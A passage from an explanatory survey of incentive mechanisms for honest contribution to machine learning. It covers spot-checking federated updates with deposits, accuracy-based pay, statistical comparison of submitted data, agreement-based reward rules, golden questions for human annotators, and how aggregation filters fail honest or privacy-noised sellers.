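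Repeating all the work is slow, taking about 1,920 seconds for five users who train a tiny image classifier for 1,000 rounds. Su and colleagues calculate what happens if the server repeats only a sample of it and one user skips 100 of the 1,000 rounds. They allow a 1% chance of wrongly failing an honest user and set the deposit 10% above the minimum that deters cheating.

| Share of updates checked | Chance of catching the user | Deposit, as a multiple of the cost saved | Checking time in seconds |
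|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 1.11 | 192 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 1.12 | 96 |
| 1% | 63% | 1.76 | 19 |

Checking 5% instead of 10% halves the work and barely changes the deposit, because a user who skips 100 rounds has 100 chances of being caught.

A user who skips all 1,000 rounds saves ten times as much, so these deposits are too small to deter them. The server can also withhold the payment, which is at least as large as the cost of honest work. Checking even 1% of rounds is almost certain to catch such a user over 1,000 rounds, so random checks suit long jobs better than short ones.

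Repeating the training shows that users followed the instructions and used the data they committed to, but not that the data are real. A user who trains as instructed on invented examples therefore passes this check.

### Pay for accuracy instead of examples

The server can pay for results instead of counting examples. In *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023) study a user who collects data, trains a classifier and hands it over. The server measures the classifier's accuracy on test examples that the user hasn't seen and pays a fixed rate times that accuracy, so useless examples add nothing to the payment.

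Suppose the error that data can remove is $A\,n^{-\rho}$ and the server pays $k$ for each unit of accuracy. The user then does best by collecting the amount that the general exponent formula gives with $kA$ in place of $A$. If $k$ equalled the full value of accuracy to the server, the user would collect the ideal amount, but the server would pay out everything the model is worth. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore set $k$ to a fraction of that value:

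$$\frac{1}{(1+\rho)^{(1+\rho)/\rho}}$$

With $\rho = 1/2$, this is about 30%, so if a perfect classifier is worth $1,000, the server pays $296 times the accuracy. The user collects 44% of the ideal amount of data, and the server earns at least 70% of what it would earn if it could see the user's work and knew the best achievable accuracy. For any $\rho$, it earns at least 63% of that amount. When data are cheap to collect, the server can set the rate without knowing the best achievable accuracy.

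A single test example is enough in theory. The server pays $296 if the classifier gets it right and nothing otherwise, and the user's average pay is the same as with a large test. This works only for users who don't mind risk, but most people do.

The formula also doesn't account for guessing, which is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so a user who collects no data would still earn $148 on average. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues rule out negative payments, so the server can't charge users for bad models, but with a larger test set it could pay only for accuracy above the guessing rate.

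When many users contribute to one joint model, the server has to divide the credit among them. The Shapley value does this, but with ten users the server would have to estimate how well a model trained on each of the 1,024 possible groups' data works.

### Compare each user's data with everyone else's

If users draw their data from the same source, the server can check each user's data against the others'. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) builds on a standard statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution.

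Suppose the data are people's ages. To check one user's data, the server picks a random age from the other users' data, say 40, and calculates the share of their remaining ages that are 40 or below. It calculates the same share for the user's own data. The user's loss is the squared difference between the two shares, and a higher loss means lower pay. For text or images, a neural network first turns each example into several hundred numbers, and the server averages the losses over these numbers.

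More real data bring a lower loss. For data such as exact ages, an honest user's expected loss in a direct comparison is

$$\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of examples from the user and $m$ the number from others. With $m = 1{,}000$, the loss is 0.0018 for 100 examples and 0.0035 for 50. A user who sends each of 50 examples twice still has a loss of 0.0035, because copying everything leaves the shares unchanged.

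Inventing new values is harder to rule out. In a simulation with yes-or-no data, users could lower their loss under three standard tests by adding made-up answers. Clinton and colleagues prevent this by having the server use each user's submission to make the best possible guess about the other users' data. They prove that each user's best strategy is then to be honest if everyone else is. But the server must know in advance how likely different distributions are, and making the guess can take a lot of computing.

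Their simpler version needs no such knowledge. It guarantees that lying can lower a user's expected loss by at most a small amount, which shrinks as the data grow. This guarantee is weak because an honest user's loss never exceeds that amount, so it would hold even if fake data brought the loss down to zero.

The evidence for the simpler version therefore comes from experiments. One user submitted a set of genuine questions along with an equal number made up by a small language model. The fakes raised the user's loss from 0.0003 to 0.0011 with 500 genuine questions, and from 0.00003 to 0.0005 with 2,500. Made-up flower pictures had a similar effect. The standard tests also caught these fakes. The generators were small, and a better one would presumably raise the loss less.

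### Score the agreement between updates

The comparison above requires the server to hold the data, so it suits crowd-sourced learning and data markets. For federated learning, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, compare updates instead. Their rule looks only at whether each update raises or lowers each of the model's parameters:

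1. The server pairs two users.
2. For a given parameter, it adds a point if both users moved it in the same direction.
3. It then takes one user's direction on a second parameter and the other's on a third, and subtracts a point if they match.

The third step removes agreement by chance. Someone who reports "up" for everything loses in the third step what they gain in the second, so they earn nothing on average.

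Suppose an honest user's direction is right 70% of the time, and "up" and "down" are equally common. Two honest users then agree on 58% of parameters, compared with 50% by chance, so each earns an average of 0.08 points per parameter. If a fifth of the users reverse every direction, an honest user's expected reward falls to 0.048, and if half do, it falls to zero. An older rule, Correlated Agreement, paid for any pair of answers that occurred together more often than chance would predict, so a user who reversed every answer earned as much as an honest one.

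Witt and colleagues prove that honesty earns users the most under their reward rule, as long as fewer than half the users cheat and each user's signals are better than guesses. In tests on fine-tuning language models in four subject areas, users who sent honest updates earned the most, free-riders earned about zero and users who reversed their updates lost points. The rule also gave a lower reward to the one poor contributor among five in a factory's circuit-board inspection system, although that test used only 672 images.

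The score shows that a user trained, but it's a poor measure of how much. A user who trains on 50 examples instead of 100 sends a noisier update and earns somewhat less, but the drop in pay isn't tied to the 50 cents saved. A free-rider could also send back the model's last change, which might agree with honest users' updates more often than chance because training often continues in the same direction.

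### Hide questions with known answers

People who help train language models often read two answers and choose the better one. To catch those who choose at random, a company can mix in questions whose answers it already knows and pay a bonus for getting them right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions need clear answers and should look like the others, because annotators who can spot the checks will make an effort only on those.

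To find such questions, they took those on which an existing model of human preferences was most confident. They recruited 90 people online to answer nine questions each, including two checks. The bonus was half the base pay. Half of the participants got ordinary questions with clear answers as checks, and the others got the same questions with an added instruction to select a particular response. The table shows accuracy on the other seven questions.

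| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary questions were better at separating careful people from careless ones, though the groups were small. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it.

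The audit inequality applies here too. Someone who guesses on two questions with two possible answers each gets both right 25% of the time. A careful person who answers each question correctly 95% of the time passes 90% of the time. Careful work raises expected pay by 65% of the bonus, or about a third of the base pay, so the bonus motivates only people who would make the extra effort for less than that. Asking more questions catches more guessers, but if people must get all of them right, a careful person passes a ten-question check only 60% of the time.

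The company can lower the pass mark, but Liu and colleagues prove that annotators facing a fixed pass mark reduce their effort until they are just above it. Some of them then fail by bad luck, so adding questions only slowly reduces the risk of failure for someone working at the intended level. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts that risk by a factor of only about 2.4. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens of questions and a hundred.

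Many questions have no correct answer because people disagree about which response is better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether annotators' answers are consistent with one another instead of comparing them with an expert's. It also compares an all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises steadily with the average score. Quadrupling the number of checked answers cuts the company's shortfall from the ideal to about a quarter of its original size when pay rises with the score, but only to about half with the bonus.

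### When honest users fail

Some checks penalise the honest users the server most wants to keep. Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz (2025), in *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces*, simulated a market with ten sellers of updates, three of them dishonest, where a filter decides which updates the buyer accepts and pays for. On photographs, a filter that looks for clusters of similar updates rejected 37.5% of the honest sellers' updates. On hospital records, it accepted 52.5% of the honest updates and 57.2% of the dishonest ones. Honest hospitals' updates vary because they treat different patients, while the dishonest sellers coordinated theirs.

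The same problem affects agreement scores. If one user has only pictures of cats and another has only pictures of dogs, neither can confirm the other's work, and both earn nothing under Witt and colleagues' rule.

Privacy protection makes filters reject more honest updates. Song and colleagues had the honest sellers add random noise to their updates, as users do in the contract by Wu and colleagues. At the strongest level of protection, the cluster filter accepted 37.1% of honest updates, down from 64.2%. A filter that compares updates with the buyer's own data accepted 51.0%, down from 99.7%. Dishonest sellers added no noise, and the cluster filter accepted their updates more often as the honest updates spread out. A server that asks for noise should therefore set its limits using honest updates that contain noise, and expect to catch fewer cheats.

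Repeating a user's work avoids the problem of unusual data because it compares the user's update only with that user's own data.

Collusion is harder to handle. In Song and colleagues' market, dishonest sellers who imitated their estimate of a typical honest update got past the cluster filter 80% of the time, and those who knew exactly what one looked like succeeded 98% of the time. One person can also pose as several sellers, since users can forge their identities (*Towards Verifiable Federated Learning*, 2022). An agreement score that works with an honest majority doesn't protect against one person who holds most of the accounts. A group of hospitals can check who its members are, but an app that anyone can join needs to require proof of identity or a deposit for each account before it pays for agreement.
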